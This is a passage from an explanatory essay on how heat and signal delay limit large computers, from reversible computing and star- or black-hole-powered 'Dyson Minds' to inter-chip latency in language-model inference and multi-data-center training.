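Present electronics would fail far below 3,600 K, so the last column is closer to what engineers could build. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a sphere at a twelfth of the temperature can have only about 1/20,000 of the radius. Even at 3,600 K, a sphere the size of Jupiter could produce only 0.4 watts per cubic meter, about 1/35,000 as much as brain tissue. Sandberg concludes that any planet-sized computer would either consist mostly of passive memory or use reversible computing.

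### Slower parts, larger machines

An ordinary computer constantly discards information. When it adds 2 and 4 and keeps only the 6, the inputs can't be recovered, because 1 and 5 give the same sum. Erasing a bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, and conventional computers use around 100 million times as much, according to the first part of *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020).

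A reversible computer avoids the minimum by keeping enough information to undo every step. It can run a program, copy the answer, and then run the program backward to clear its memory without erasing anything. Bradbury, who worked on designs for star-sized computers in the 1990s, pointed out in a December 1999 message that this involves a tradeoff. A reversible machine needs more circuits, and it takes extra time to run its calculations backward.

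Reversible steps still produce some heat, but the amount per step falls in proportion to the speed. A machine at half speed produces half the heat per step and takes half as many steps per second, so it uses a quarter of the power. In Sandberg's example, quantum-dot logic at about 3 percent of full speed gives off a thousandth of the heat. The sphere can then be 1,000 times as wide and hold a billion times as many parts. Each part is about 32 times slower, but the whole performs about 32 million times as many operations per second.

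The slower clock also allows larger synchronized regions. If the original cycle is one nanosecond, they can now be about 9.5 meters wide instead of 30 centimeters. But the sphere has become 1,000 times as wide, so it contains about 32,000 times as many regions. Light took about 3,100 cycles to cross the original machine and takes about 99,000 to cross the new one. Sandberg writes that the regions get larger, but the whole grows faster and becomes less unified.

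The larger machine is less unified because of its size, not its slower clock. If the builders slowed the original sphere's clock to 3 percent of its speed but kept the sphere the same size, light would cross it in about 99 cycles, and its parts would be more closely connected than before. However, the builders would give up the extra computing power of a larger machine.

Earley proves that no design can do better than this trade between heat and speed. In a large sphere, the total rate of ordinary computing grows only with the surface area, as *R*<sup>2</sup>, so most of the interior must stay idle or serve as memory. The total rate of reversible computing grows as *R*<sup>2.5</sup>, although the speed of each part falls as 1/√*R*. This advantage may end at some size, because random faults, such as damage from radioactive decay, occur throughout the volume and every repair produces heat.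 Once repairs use up the cooling capacity, surface area limits larger reversible machines too.

### Why slow parts struggle to meet

Reversible computers have a synchronization problem in addition to signal delay. The second part of *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) compares two parts that need to exchange results to two wagons on crossing tracks, which can pass the crossing only if both are there at once. In an ordinary computer, the first wagon waits for the second. But waiting is irreversible, because the machine must erase its record of how long the wagon has waited, which uses energy. When energy is scarce, the wagon instead drifts back and forth near the crossing until the other happens to arrive.

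Let *b* be a part's forward movements minus its backward ones, as a share of all its movements. If *b* is one in 100, a step that one part takes independently needs about 100 attempts, but a step that two parts must take together needs about 10,000. In a machine limited by cooling, *b* is inversely proportional to the square root of the machine's width. A machine 100 times as wide therefore takes 10 times as long for independent steps and 100 times as long for joint ones. The time for a joint step grows in proportion to width, as light-speed delay does, but this slowdown affects neighboring parts as much as distant ones.

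The effect can be far larger than the delay from light. Earley describes a sphere one meter in radius, filled with molecular computers 10 nanometers wide that each attempt one step per second. With 500 watts of cooling per square meter, *b* could be about 0.4, so joint steps would take only a few seconds. In a sphere 1,000 kilometers in radius, the same formulas give about 42 minutes for an independent step and ten weeks for a joint one, while light would cross the sphere in 7 milliseconds. Faster molecules would not shorten the joint step, because the rate of joint steps depends only on the power available to each part.

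A designer can help by making joint steps rare and giving the parts that need them a larger share of the power, but the proportion of parts that can synchronize at any one time still falls as the machine grows. Earley's later thesis, *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021), finds that communication reduces the advantage of reversible computing without eliminating it. A large reversible computer is therefore best suited to work that divides into nearly independent pieces, even if its parts are close together.

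### Room for pipes and wires

A machine can also pump its heat to the surface, or to radiators much larger than its surface. The pipes take up room. In Sandberg's model, each new layer of a growing sphere has to include enough piping to carry away the heat from everything inside it. If *V* is the volume of computing hardware within radius *R*, and a square meter of pipe can carry *X* watts, then

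d*V*/d*R* = 4π*R*<sup>2</sup> − *PV*/*X*

In a large sphere, about 3*X*/(*PR*) of the volume can compute. Doubling the sphere's width halves this fraction, so the computing volume again grows only in proportion to the surface area.

Sandberg assumes that a square meter of pipe carries 100,000 watts of heat. In a sphere one kilometer in radius, quantum-dot logic running at full speed could occupy about 0.5 percent of the volume. The post gives 0.1 percent, but its equation yields the higher figure. At 3 percent speed, the logic could occupy 86 percent. In a sphere 1,000 kilometers in radius, logic at the slower speed could occupy only 0.5 percent. The one-kilometer sphere at full speed would produce about 1.25 trillion watts of heat and need about 2,700 square kilometers of radiator at room temperature.

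Sandberg accounts for the space taken up by coolant pipes but leaves out the power needed to pump the coolant, which Bradbury thought was the greater obstacle. Drawing on designs by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, Bradbury noted that a one-cubic-centimeter computer using 100,000 watts might use tens of percent of its power to move coolant. For a planet-sized computer, he put the share above 99.999 percent. He gave no derivation for that figure, and slower hardware would need much less pumping, but it suggests that Sandberg's pipe model is optimistic for fast hardware.

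Wires also take up space, and Sandberg's model leaves them out. If every part were wired to every other, an Earth-sized ball filled entirely with wires one micrometer thick could connect only about 18 trillion parts. That is one part per cube nearly 400 meters wide. A practical design has to connect most parts only to their neighbors, as brains and parallel computers do.

### Shells around a star

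A planet-sized machine also needs a power source. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might surround its star with material that captures all the light, now called a Dyson sphere. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) turns this idea into a design for a computer. It has several shells of orbiting computers, nested like Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each of the others runs on the waste heat of the shell inside it.

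Bradbury chose the design partly to reduce delay. According to *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a message from the same discussion, each shell orbits as close to the star as it can without its material overheating. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury added that most messages would travel inward, over shorter paths, while heat traveled outward to slower layers. Even so, a complete outer shell around the Sun at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, would have a radius about 26 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and light would take about seven hours to cross it.

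Bradbury agreed that such a brain would think more slowly as it grew, and said that growth brought diminishing returns. He also considered cold, planet-like computers, which would be more compact and use much less than the star's full output. They would have less total computing power but better communication, and he suspected, based on the human brain, that communication might matter more. He thought the best arrangement depended on the problem the machine was working on.

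Later calculations weaken the case for the outer shells. Bradbury expected a single shell to use about 30 percent of a star's energy, and nested shells 80 to 90 percent. But *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) finds little or no advantage in nesting when each shell works near the physical limit. Erasing a bit creates a minimum amount of entropy, or disorder, which the system must radiate away. The amount it can radiate depends on the star's output and the temperature of the outermost surface, so adding shells inside that surface does not raise the total. Nesting might still help if the machines fall well short of the limit.

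A bigger and cooler sphere can erase more bits with the same starlight, because each erasure takes less energy at a lower temperature. But doubling the computing rate requires halving the temperature, which takes 16 times the area and four times the radius, so signals take four times as long to cross. Wright's earlier paper, *Dyson Spheres* (2020), also finds strongly diminishing returns. For activities that turn all their energy into waste heat, a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be 93 percent efficient. A larger sphere with 99 percent efficiency would need building material with 2.4 times the mass of the Sun.

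Wright concludes that the best use of mass is generally a small, hot sphere. A small sphere also keeps signal delays short. Builders would have reason to accept long delays mainly if they had spare material and wanted as much computing as possible from one star.

### Swarms around black holes

The largest designs use black holes with millions or billions of times the mass of the Sun. Gas falling toward such a black hole gets so hot that it can outshine a galaxy. In June 2025, about 25 researchers met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss minds that might run on this power and how astronomers could detect them. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes the discussions. It is speculative, but it contains the most detailed recent treatment of how delay would affect a mind of this size.

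A Dyson Mind would be a swarm of separate machines around a star or black hole, since a rigid shell would be unstable. Curtis and colleagues put the signal delay at about 10 minutes for a swarm around a Sun-like star. Around a giant black hole, the delay would range from days to several years. If the swarm had a radius of one parsec, light would take 3.3 years to travel from the center to the edge. Sending a question from one edge to the opposite edge and getting an answer would take about 13 years.

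Heat again sets the minimum distance. Around a black hole of a million solar masses that consumes gas at close to the maximum rate, a computer at room temperature would have to stay about one parsec away. The black hole at the center of our galaxy is so dim that a swarm could orbit at about 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, or 14 light-hours. At a given temperature, the safe distance grows with the square root of the power, so a source 100 times as bright makes the delay ten times as long. Curtis and colleagues suggest that latency may affect whether the swarm works as one mind more than the power supply does.

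Orbital motion adds another complication, because machines that start out close together drift apart. One proposed remedy is to keep each piece of data in a fixed place by having each moving machine pass its data to the one behind it in the ring. This would take a good deal of power and constant error correction.

The workshop considered sending bulk data by physical couriers, which would carry storage devices along orbits between distant parts of the swarm. Around a black hole of ten million solar masses, one orbit at a distance of one parsec takes about 30,000 years. A radio link running at a few gigabits per second would need about that long to send a zettabyte (a trillion gigabytes), so a courier carrying more than that would deliver its data sooner.

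The comparison assumes a single modest link. With 1,000 links in parallel, the courier would need to carry 1,000 zettabytes to match them, and a swarm with the energy of billions of stars could presumably power many links. Couriers could move archives, but they would be far too slow to deliver the results that distant parts need for their next decision. Curtis and colleagues therefore propose sending urgent messages by light or radio and bulk data by courier.

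### Fast local and slow global reasoning

Curtis and colleagues expect that a Dyson Mind could never keep all its parts tightly synchronized, so its designers should make sure it doesn't need to. They propose several layers that think at different speeds. Fast controllers would sit near the machines that collect energy and shed heat. Above them, each ring would have a few coordinators. If unity mattered to the mind, a global layer would combine information from the whole swarm over long periods. The slow layers would shape the goals and incentives of the fast ones, which would do most of the computing.

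In such a design, a local controller might steer around debris within seconds, a ring might take days to redistribute its power, and the whole mind might take decades to decide whether to move closer to the black hole.

The workshop's rule for programs is "map locally, reduce rarely." Mapping means that each machine works separately on its own data, and reducing means combining the results. If a swarm one parsec in radius combined its results once every thousand years, and did nothing else during the 13 years each exchange took, it would lose only 1.3 percent of its time.

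Evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions and build on the best, suit this rule well because they can run separately in each region and exchange their best solutions when orbits bring the regions together. They also keep working if a region is lost. Another option is a mixture of experts, in which specialized programs each handle one kind of problem and seldom communicate. Curtis and colleagues warn that programs of this kind are "not ideal" if the goal is a single coherent mind.

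### One large mind or many smaller ones

In an essay for Nautilus, the astronomer Gregory Laughlin doubts that a mind much larger than a star could have done anything yet. He estimates that signals can cross a human brain two trillion times in a lifetime, and writes that the same number of crossings in a brain the size of the solar system would take longer than the age of the universe. This holds only if the solar system's boundary is drawn very far out. Two trillion crossings would take about 1.9 billion years in a brain as wide as Neptune's orbit, and about 63 million years in one as wide as Earth's orbit. Laughlin also estimates that signals could have crossed the galaxy only about 10,000 times since it formed, although a width of 100,000 light-years would permit roughly ten times as many.

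In a layered mind, the number of times signals could cross the whole mind would limit only its global decisions. Even a mind the size of the galaxy would have had time for tens of thousands of these. Evolution might still have had too little time to produce such a mind, but engineers could build one.

One of the two possibilities the workshop considered for a swarm was a coherent mind, whose machines remain parts of a single entity. Curtis and colleagues write that such a mind may have no maximum size, provided that its architecture can adapt to the growing delays. Their claim depends heavily on this condition, but they don't say how to tell whether an architecture has adapted or has broken up into several minds. They do say that builders would have to add to the swarm piece by piece, so its purpose would have to stay the same for tens of thousands of years.

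The swarm could instead be an ecosystem of separate minds. Different regions could develop their own cultures and strategies, cooperate on some matters and compete on others, and share little more than a way of exchanging messages. The swarm could still show a kind of collective intelligence, as ant colonies and humanity do. It would also need some common rules, because without active steering, collisions could destroy it within a few orbits.

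Curtis and colleagues do not choose between a coherent mind and an ecosystem, and they allow for mixtures. A coherent mind could set aside part of itself as an ecosystem, and an unplanned swarm might become coherent because its members had to coordinate their orbits. Signal delay alone doesn't settle the question. In a swarm with a radius of one parsec, a new plan from the center reaches every machine within 3.3 years, so the center could send thousands of plans while the swarm was under construction, though the regions would still have to follow them.

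## Running one AI model on chips that are far apart

Large language models already run as single systems spread over many chips, and engineers can time every message between those chips. A model can need hundreds of these exchanges for each token it generates.

### One token's path

A language model passes a list of numbers, which may be 10,000 long, through its layers. Each layer processes the list in two steps. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, the feed-forward network, transforms the list using large tables of parameters. Engineers have three main ways to divide this work among chips.

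Tensor parallelism splits the model within layers, giving every chip a slice of every table. This makes the model faster because all the chips read their slices from memory at the same time. Each chip computes a partial result, and the group must add these results together, in a step called an all-reduce, before any chip can continue. *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) counts two all-reduces per layer, one after each half of the layer.

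Pipeline parallelism splits a model by layers, giving the first chip the first few layers, the next chip the next few, and so on. It needs only one hand-off at each boundary between chips. But the chips work on a token in turn, so it doesn't process a single token any faster.

Splitting by experts suits models that keep most of their parameters in separate subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). The chips send the token's numbers to the chosen experts and then collect the results, which again takes two exchanges per layer. Some experts are used more than others, and *FLINT* (2026) identifies this imbalance as the main reason chips wait for one another.

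Because the model runs its layers in order and writes one token at a time, all these exchanges must finish, one after another, before it can start the next token. If the model is split by layers, the last chip must also send the chosen token back to the first. Copies of the model that serve different users exchange nothing with each other. Reading a prompt takes fewer exchanges per token than writing, because the prompt's tokens already exist, so thousands of them can go through a layer together and share the same two exchanges.

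### How much distance an exchange allows

Suppose a model has 100 layers, each split across chips, so that each token takes 200 exchanges between chips. At 1,000 tokens a second, each exchange can take at most 5 microseconds (millionths of a second). Light covers one kilometer of optical fiber in that time, so the chips can be at most one kilometer apart, even if switching and arithmetic take no time. If each exchange needs a reply, the limit is 500 meters. Without a reply, the limit rises to 10 kilometers at 100 tokens a second, and to 200 kilometers at 5 tokens a second, which is about as fast as people read.

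If half the chips are at one site and half are at another 1,000 kilometers away, each crossing takes 5 milliseconds. Splitting every layer between the sites means a token takes at least one second. If instead the first site runs layers 1 to 50 and the second runs layers 51 to 100, the first sends the list of numbers to the second, which sends back the chosen token. These two crossings take about 10 milliseconds per token. The list is only about 20 kilobytes, so the link's bandwidth hardly matters.

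The difference grows with the length of the task. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) notes that some coding and agent tasks may take millions of tokens per request. A chain of 100,000 tokens would take at least 28 hours with every layer split between the two sites. With the model cut only once, signal travel would add about 17 minutes. A compact machine writing 1,000 tokens a second would finish in 100 seconds.

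Distance slows each conversation, but it need not reduce the system's total output. While one user's numbers are in transit, the chips can work on another's. If computing and travel each take 10 milliseconds per token, every user gets 50 tokens a second instead of 100, but running twice as many conversations at once can keep the chips busy. This requires more memory, since each conversation has its own stored data. Bilardi and Preparata showed that this way of hiding delay must fail in a large enough machine, but it can easily hide the few milliseconds of delay between cities.

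Operators can also read the prompt and write the response on different servers, which Ma and Patterson note is common. This requires one transfer of the stored results of reading. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts their size at 36 gigabytes for a 100,000-token prompt to Mistral Large 2. Sending that much over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes about three seconds, while 1,000 kilometers of distance adds only 5 milliseconds, so bandwidth is the main constraint.

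### Measured delays in present hardware

Chip engineers use "speed of light" to mean the shortest time their hardware allows, even when that limit has little to do with light. Shen and colleagues measured this minimum for an all-reduce between Nvidia GB200 accelerators at 1.404 microseconds. Writing data to another chip takes 0.792 microseconds of that, and two round trips between each chip's processing units and its own cache take the rest. If the signal travels through two meters of cable, propagation delay is about 0.01 microseconds, less than 1 percent of the minimum.

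Software adds more delay. On four GB200s, a standard method took 11.0 microseconds for small messages, and new software from Shen and colleagues took 2.37. The new software cut the time per token by 8.7 percent in a test with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Much of the speedup came from removing barriers, which are points where each chip waits until all the others signal that they are ready.

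In tests by Taneja and colleagues, barriers took up 32 to 62 percent of the time for small exchanges. To reduce this delay, they have chips fetch one another's results before confirming that the results are ready. The chips then check, and repeat the exchange if they fetched too early. The database that Brooker describes uses a similar approach across continents.

The table compares each exchange time with the distance light would travel through fiber in that time. The B300 figure comes from Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *flash-comm*, and the desktop figures come from *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026).

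| Exchange | Time | Equivalent length of fiber |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware minimum, GB200 | 1.4 µs | 280 m |
| New software, four GB200s | 2.4 µs | 470 m |
| Small all-reduce, B300 server | 3.3 µs | 670 m |
| Standard method, four GB200s | 11 µs | 2.2 km |
| Two servers of eight H100s, by Erdil's formula | 25 µs | 5 km |
| Two desktop machines, fast protocol | 27 µs | 5.4 km |
| Two desktop machines, ordinary internet protocol | 143 µs | 29 km |

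Sending data to another server is slow even when that server is only a few meters away. Erdil's formula, taken from Nvidia's code, adds 10 microseconds each time the number of servers doubles, the same delay as two kilometers of fiber. Shen and colleagues report that the chips sharing a model's layers therefore usually belong to one tightly linked group, such as the 72 chips of a GB200 rack.

On the desktop machines, the faster way to split a model depended on latency. For a model with 64 exchanges per token, the exchanges took an estimated 9.1 milliseconds per token with the ordinary protocol and 1.7 with one that writes directly into the other machine's memory. Splitting within layers was slower than splitting by layers with the first protocol but faster with the second. Switching protocols saved as much time per exchange as moving the machines 23 kilometers closer together would.

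Taneja and colleagues also measured the total time per token. Llama 3.1 8B took 2.73 milliseconds per token on one H200 accelerator and 1.43 on eight, so eight times the hardware gave less than twice the speed. On eight accelerators, all-reduces took about 30 percent of the time, or roughly 6.7 microseconds for each of the 64 per token. Signal travel through two meters of cable per all-reduce would account for 0.64 microseconds per token, less than 0.05 percent of the total.

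The share of time spent on exchanges differs in other systems. Wang and colleagues found that it was 11.4 percent in one workload, and *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 30 to 40 percent when many chips share each layer. Within a single server or rack, signal propagation accounts for a negligible part of this time.

### Why more chips eventually slow a model down

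Most of the time not spent on exchanges between chips goes into reading memory. The chips must read the model's parameters again for every pass. Llama 3 70B's parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and an H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second, so one chip would need 42 milliseconds per token even if the model fitted in its memory. Arithmetic is much quicker. *FLINT* reports that it takes 0.1 to 1.9 percent of the time per token when a system serves one to four requests at once.

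Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, asked how far extra chips can shorten this. In the simplest version of the model, for short prompts and small batches,

time per token = 2*Lrh*(√*N* − 1) + *M*/*N*

Here *L* is the number of layers, *r* the number of all-reduces per layer, *h* the delay between neighboring chips, *N* the number of chips, and *M* the time one chip would need to read all the parameters. Erdil sets *r* to four rather than two, because large groups of chips must slice the tables in two directions.

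Adding chips shrinks the second term but increases the first, because more chips must join each exchange, so there is a fastest group size regardless of budget. With *h* at one microsecond, Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 26 H100s, at 234 tokens a second. For large models, halving *h* cuts the minimum time per token by about 37 percent, while doubling memory speed cuts it by only about 21 percent. Erdil concludes that exchange latency is the main limit on token speed when prompts are short. With long prompts, chips spend much more time reading the stored results of earlier tokens, and memory usually becomes the limit.

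In the same formula, moving neighboring chips 200 meters apart adds a microsecond to *h*. This shrinks the fastest group from 26 chips to 16 and cuts the top speed from 234 tokens a second to 154. From about 26 kilometers on, a single chip is fastest, provided it has enough memory, and splitting within layers gains nothing. The best group size shrinks gradually as delay grows, without the sharp cutoff that the size rule *d* ≤ *vT* suggests.

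Newer chips have faster memory, which makes quick exchanges between chips more valuable. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) modeled present and future hardware and found that exchanges must take around one microsecond, or the extra memory speed is wasted. They expect hardware to reach more than 2,000 tokens a second per user, but think 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms. The GB200 measurements support this. At 1.404 microseconds each, 200 exchanges take 0.28 milliseconds, which would limit the 100-layer model to about 3,600 passes a second even if reading its parameters took no time.

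### The fastest speeds of 2026

Ordinary service is much slower than the records. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes a benchmark result from November 2026 in which a rack of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips gave each user 160.9 tokens a second with five requests at once, and 31.9 with 1,536. Handling more requests together lets each reading of the parameters serve more users, but each user waits longer.

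The fastest systems run the model on chips that are close together. In June, Xiaomi and its partner TileRT passed 1,000 tokens a second with a trillion-parameter model on one standard eight-GPU server, according to Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026). In November, a single session of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 848 tokens a second on a GB300 rack, according to EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. The same rack had reached 596 about a month earlier, so shorter cables cannot explain the gain.

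Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX went further in August, generating 3,400 tokens a second with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and a context of 100,000 tokens. According to CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026), GPUs read the context and up to 256 LPX accelerators in a rack generate the tokens. Groq's designs keep parameters in memory on the chip, which is far faster but much smaller than the separate memory beside a GPU. Erdil explains that earlier Groq systems made up for the small memory by splitting each model's layers across many chips.

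The next table shows how far apart the chips would have to be for light travel to take as long as everything else combined, which would halve each system's speed. The distances are for each system running the 100-layer model from the example, with one pass per token. The real models have different numbers of layers, so the distances only indicate the scale.

| System | Tokens per second for one user | Every layer split | Model cut once |
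|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin rack, 1,536 requests | 31.9 | 31 km | 3,100 km |
| Vera Rubin rack, 5 requests | 160.9 | 6.2 km | 620 km |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GB300 rack | 848 | 1.2 km | 120 km |
| Xiaomi, one server | 1,000 | 1 km | 100 km |
| Gemma 4 31B, Groq 3 LPX | 3,400 | 290 m | 29 km |

A busy commercial service could therefore split its model between two distant cities and lose less than half its speed per user. At record speeds, even a split between two neighboring cities would slow the model considerably.

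### When light would become the main delay

The timings by Taneja and colleagues allow a closer estimate for one real model. On eight H200s, Llama 3.1 8B spends about 0.43 milliseconds per token on exchanges between chips and 1.0 on memory access and other work inside them. Suppose engineers could move the chips apart without adding switches, and each exchange needed one crossing. The light's travel time would exceed the present exchange time at 1.3 kilometers and become the largest single delay at 3.1 kilometers. It would exceed the time for arithmetic at only about 90 meters, if arithmetic takes 2 percent of the time, as in the upper part of *FLINT*'s range.

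These distances shrink in proportion as chips and switches get faster. With a tenfold improvement, light travel would become the largest delay at 310 meters, about the width of a large data center. Reducing that distance to two meters would take about a 1,500-fold improvement. Some parts of the hardware could reach these speeds sooner than others. Davies and colleagues cite a specialized computer called Anton that passes a message from one chip to the next in 50 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel through 10 meters of fiber.

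Designers can also place chips farther apart by making fewer exchanges per token. In speculative decoding, a widely used method, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. If the small model drafts five tokens and the large one accepts each with a probability of 80 percent, Erdil's formula gives an average of 3.4 tokens per pass. The small model can run at one site, so the large model's chips could be up to 3.4 times as far apart for the same travel time per token. Running both halves of a layer in parallel, as Google did in its PaLM models, can halve the number of exchanges.

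Ma and Patterson suggest a more radical step for models that can tolerate imperfect communication. When a message is late, a chip could use an earlier result or made-up data instead of waiting. The model would keep its speed, but its parts would no longer all work from the same numbers.

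## Training one AI model in several data centers

In training, one exchange between sites can cover a batch of millions of tokens, whereas running a split model can take hundreds of exchanges per token. The sites can therefore be much farther apart for training. However, each exchange is far larger, and sending that much data usually causes more delay than the distance does.

### Copies that learn together

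The usual way to train at several sites is data parallelism. Each site has a complete copy of the model, spread over its own chips. Each training step has four stages.

1. The sites divide a batch of examples among themselves.
2. Each copy predicts the tokens in its share. From the errors, the site calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the error.
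3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site makes the same correction to its parameters, so the copies are identical again when the next step begins.

A signal in optical fiber takes about 0.1 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth. If a training step lasts 10 seconds, a one-way trip takes 1 percent of the step and a round trip takes 2 percent. Two sites on opposite sides of the planet could therefore train one model and lose very little time to propagation delay.

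Sending the gradient takes much longer. The gradient of a model with a trillion parameters contains a trillion numbers, or 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. A link of 1 terabit per second needs 16 seconds to carry them, which is longer than the step itself. Adding a second link of the same speed would save eight seconds, while moving the two sites next door to each other would save a tenth of a second.

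Splitting every layer between the sites would require sending far more data. In the 100-layer model from the previous section, each exchange sends about 20 kilobytes per token, and training needs about 400 exchanges per token because the calculation runs forward through the layers and then back. That comes to about 500 terabytes for a batch of 63 million tokens. Cutting the stack of layers only once would require about 1.3 terabytes in each direction, a little less than data parallelism requires.

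### A plan for 23 sites

Companies may have to train a model at several sites because no single place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, written by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov in October 2025, describes how to divide a 10-gigawatt run. Their plan would use 23 gas power plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States and link the sites with a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber.

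The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains for 100 days. Each step takes about 4.8 seconds, with another 250 milliseconds allowed for the sites to combine their gradients. The gradients travel around the ring in pieces, in both directions at once, so the propagation delay is only the time for one trip around, or 24 milliseconds. Switches add less than a millisecond. Sending the data takes about 190 milliseconds, eight times as long as the propagation delay, even though each link carries 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

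Sevilla and Troynikov estimate that this network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Builders could reduce the 190 milliseconds by adding fiber. At the planned bandwidth, they could also extend the ring to about 11,600 kilometers and still complete the exchange within 250 milliseconds.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus wherever they can get enough power for it. Long links add points of failure and require permits from many authorities, and a future training method might need to send more data than the network could carry. Home internet connections are far too slow for this kind of training. Their typical upload speed is 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, so sending the 2-terabyte gradient once would take three days.

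### The largest useful batch

The 23-site plan depends on very large batches. A gradient computed from more examples is more accurate, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, the extra accuracy hardly speeds up learning. Sevilla and Troynikov extrapolated from smaller experiments to estimate a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. They note that DeepSeek-V3's batches reached 63 million tokens.

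Smaller batches mean more steps, and every step includes a trip around the ring. The table shows the total time that signals would spend traveling if the model trained on the planned 2,000 trillion tokens.

| Tokens per batch | Training steps | Total travel time around the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 1.8 million | 12 hours |
| 63 million | 32 million | 9 days |
| 4 million | 500 million | 139 days |

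With the smallest batch, signal travel time alone would be 139 days, longer than the planned 100. Sending the data would take about three years at the planned bandwidth. More fiber could shorten that, but it would not reduce the travel time.

Batch size is also central to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), which forecasts how large a training run could get if it had to finish in three months. Its model of a neural network includes only the big matrix multiplications. A program tries every way of dividing this work among GPUs and picks the fastest.

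They predicted that bandwidth would become a problem first. As a cluster grows, each chip gets a smaller piece of the work and must move more data for each calculation. For H100 chips in servers of eight, efficiency began to drop noticeably at about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations. That was about 100 times the largest run at the time, and they expected companies to reach it in about three years.

Latency would set an absolute limit later. A model with *N* parameters needs about 20*N* training tokens under the rule they used, so batches of *b* tokens require 20*N*/*b* steps. If the model has *L* blocks of layers, each step includes at least 4*L* matrix multiplications in a row, two per block in each direction. If each takes at least *t*, the whole run takes at least

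80*NLt*/*b*

however many chips it uses. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set *b* at 4 million tokens, *L* at 100 and *t* at 9 microseconds, which covers delays inside the chip and in the network. The largest model that could finish in three months would then have about 440 trillion parameters. Its training would take about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations, in 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds each. They expected runs to reach this scale in about seven years.

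In this formula, the limit on operations is proportional to the square of *b*/(*Lt*), so a batch ten times as large raises the limit 100-fold. An extra kilometer of fiber between chips that share layers would increase *t* from 9 to 14 microseconds and lower the limit by a factor of 2.4.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph were most uncertain about how quickly the critical batch size grows as training runs get larger. They assumed it would roughly triple for every thousandfold increase in computation, but researchers at DeepSeek had found that it grew about tenfold. At that rate, efficiency would not drop until training runs reached about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered this optimistic.

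### How the forecast has held up

In October 2025, Epoch AI still considered the training run for xAI's Grok 4 the largest to date. It took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, one fortieth of the scale at which the 2024 model predicted that bandwidth would start to cause problems. If the largest runs have since grown 4.2-fold a year, the rate the forecast assumed, they are still below 10<sup>28</sup> operations.

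Hardware has also changed since the forecast, whose H100 servers each connected eight GPUs, with 400 gigabits per second for each GPU's traffic to other servers. Microsoft's newer data centers connect up to 72 GPUs in a rack, with 800 gigabits per second between GPUs in different racks, according to Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture*. The chips have become about 2.5 times faster, so network speed outside the rack has grown slightly less than chip speed. But a group of 72 GPUs can keep far more of its communication inside the rack.

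With these figures, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bandwidth formula gives a limit of about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> operations, more than 100 times their original estimate. The formula is so sensitive to its inputs that they trusted it only to within a factor of 10 or 100. Larger batches also raise both limits. DeepSeek-V3's batches were about 16 times the 4 million tokens used in the formula, which would raise the limits about 250-fold for a model of the same depth. On this evidence, neither limit is likely to stop training runs as soon as forecast.

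### Training runs across sites

Google trained its first Gemini models in more than one data center. Its network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training, with data parallelism between large groups of chips, according to the company's report on Gemini Ultra, quoted in a comment on *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*. Google did not make clear how many sites it used or how far apart they were, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI believes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in neighboring buildings, possibly on one campus.

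In 2025, NVIDIA tested a longer distance by training Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on about 3,000 GPUs divided between two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. Training ran at more than 96 percent of the speed of a single site with the same number of GPUs. Fiber adds only about 5 milliseconds each way at that distance, and the GPUs could communicate within and between the sites at the same time. To reduce traffic on the long link, NVIDIA's software can combine the gradients within each data center, exchange the totals between sites, and then distribute the result locally.

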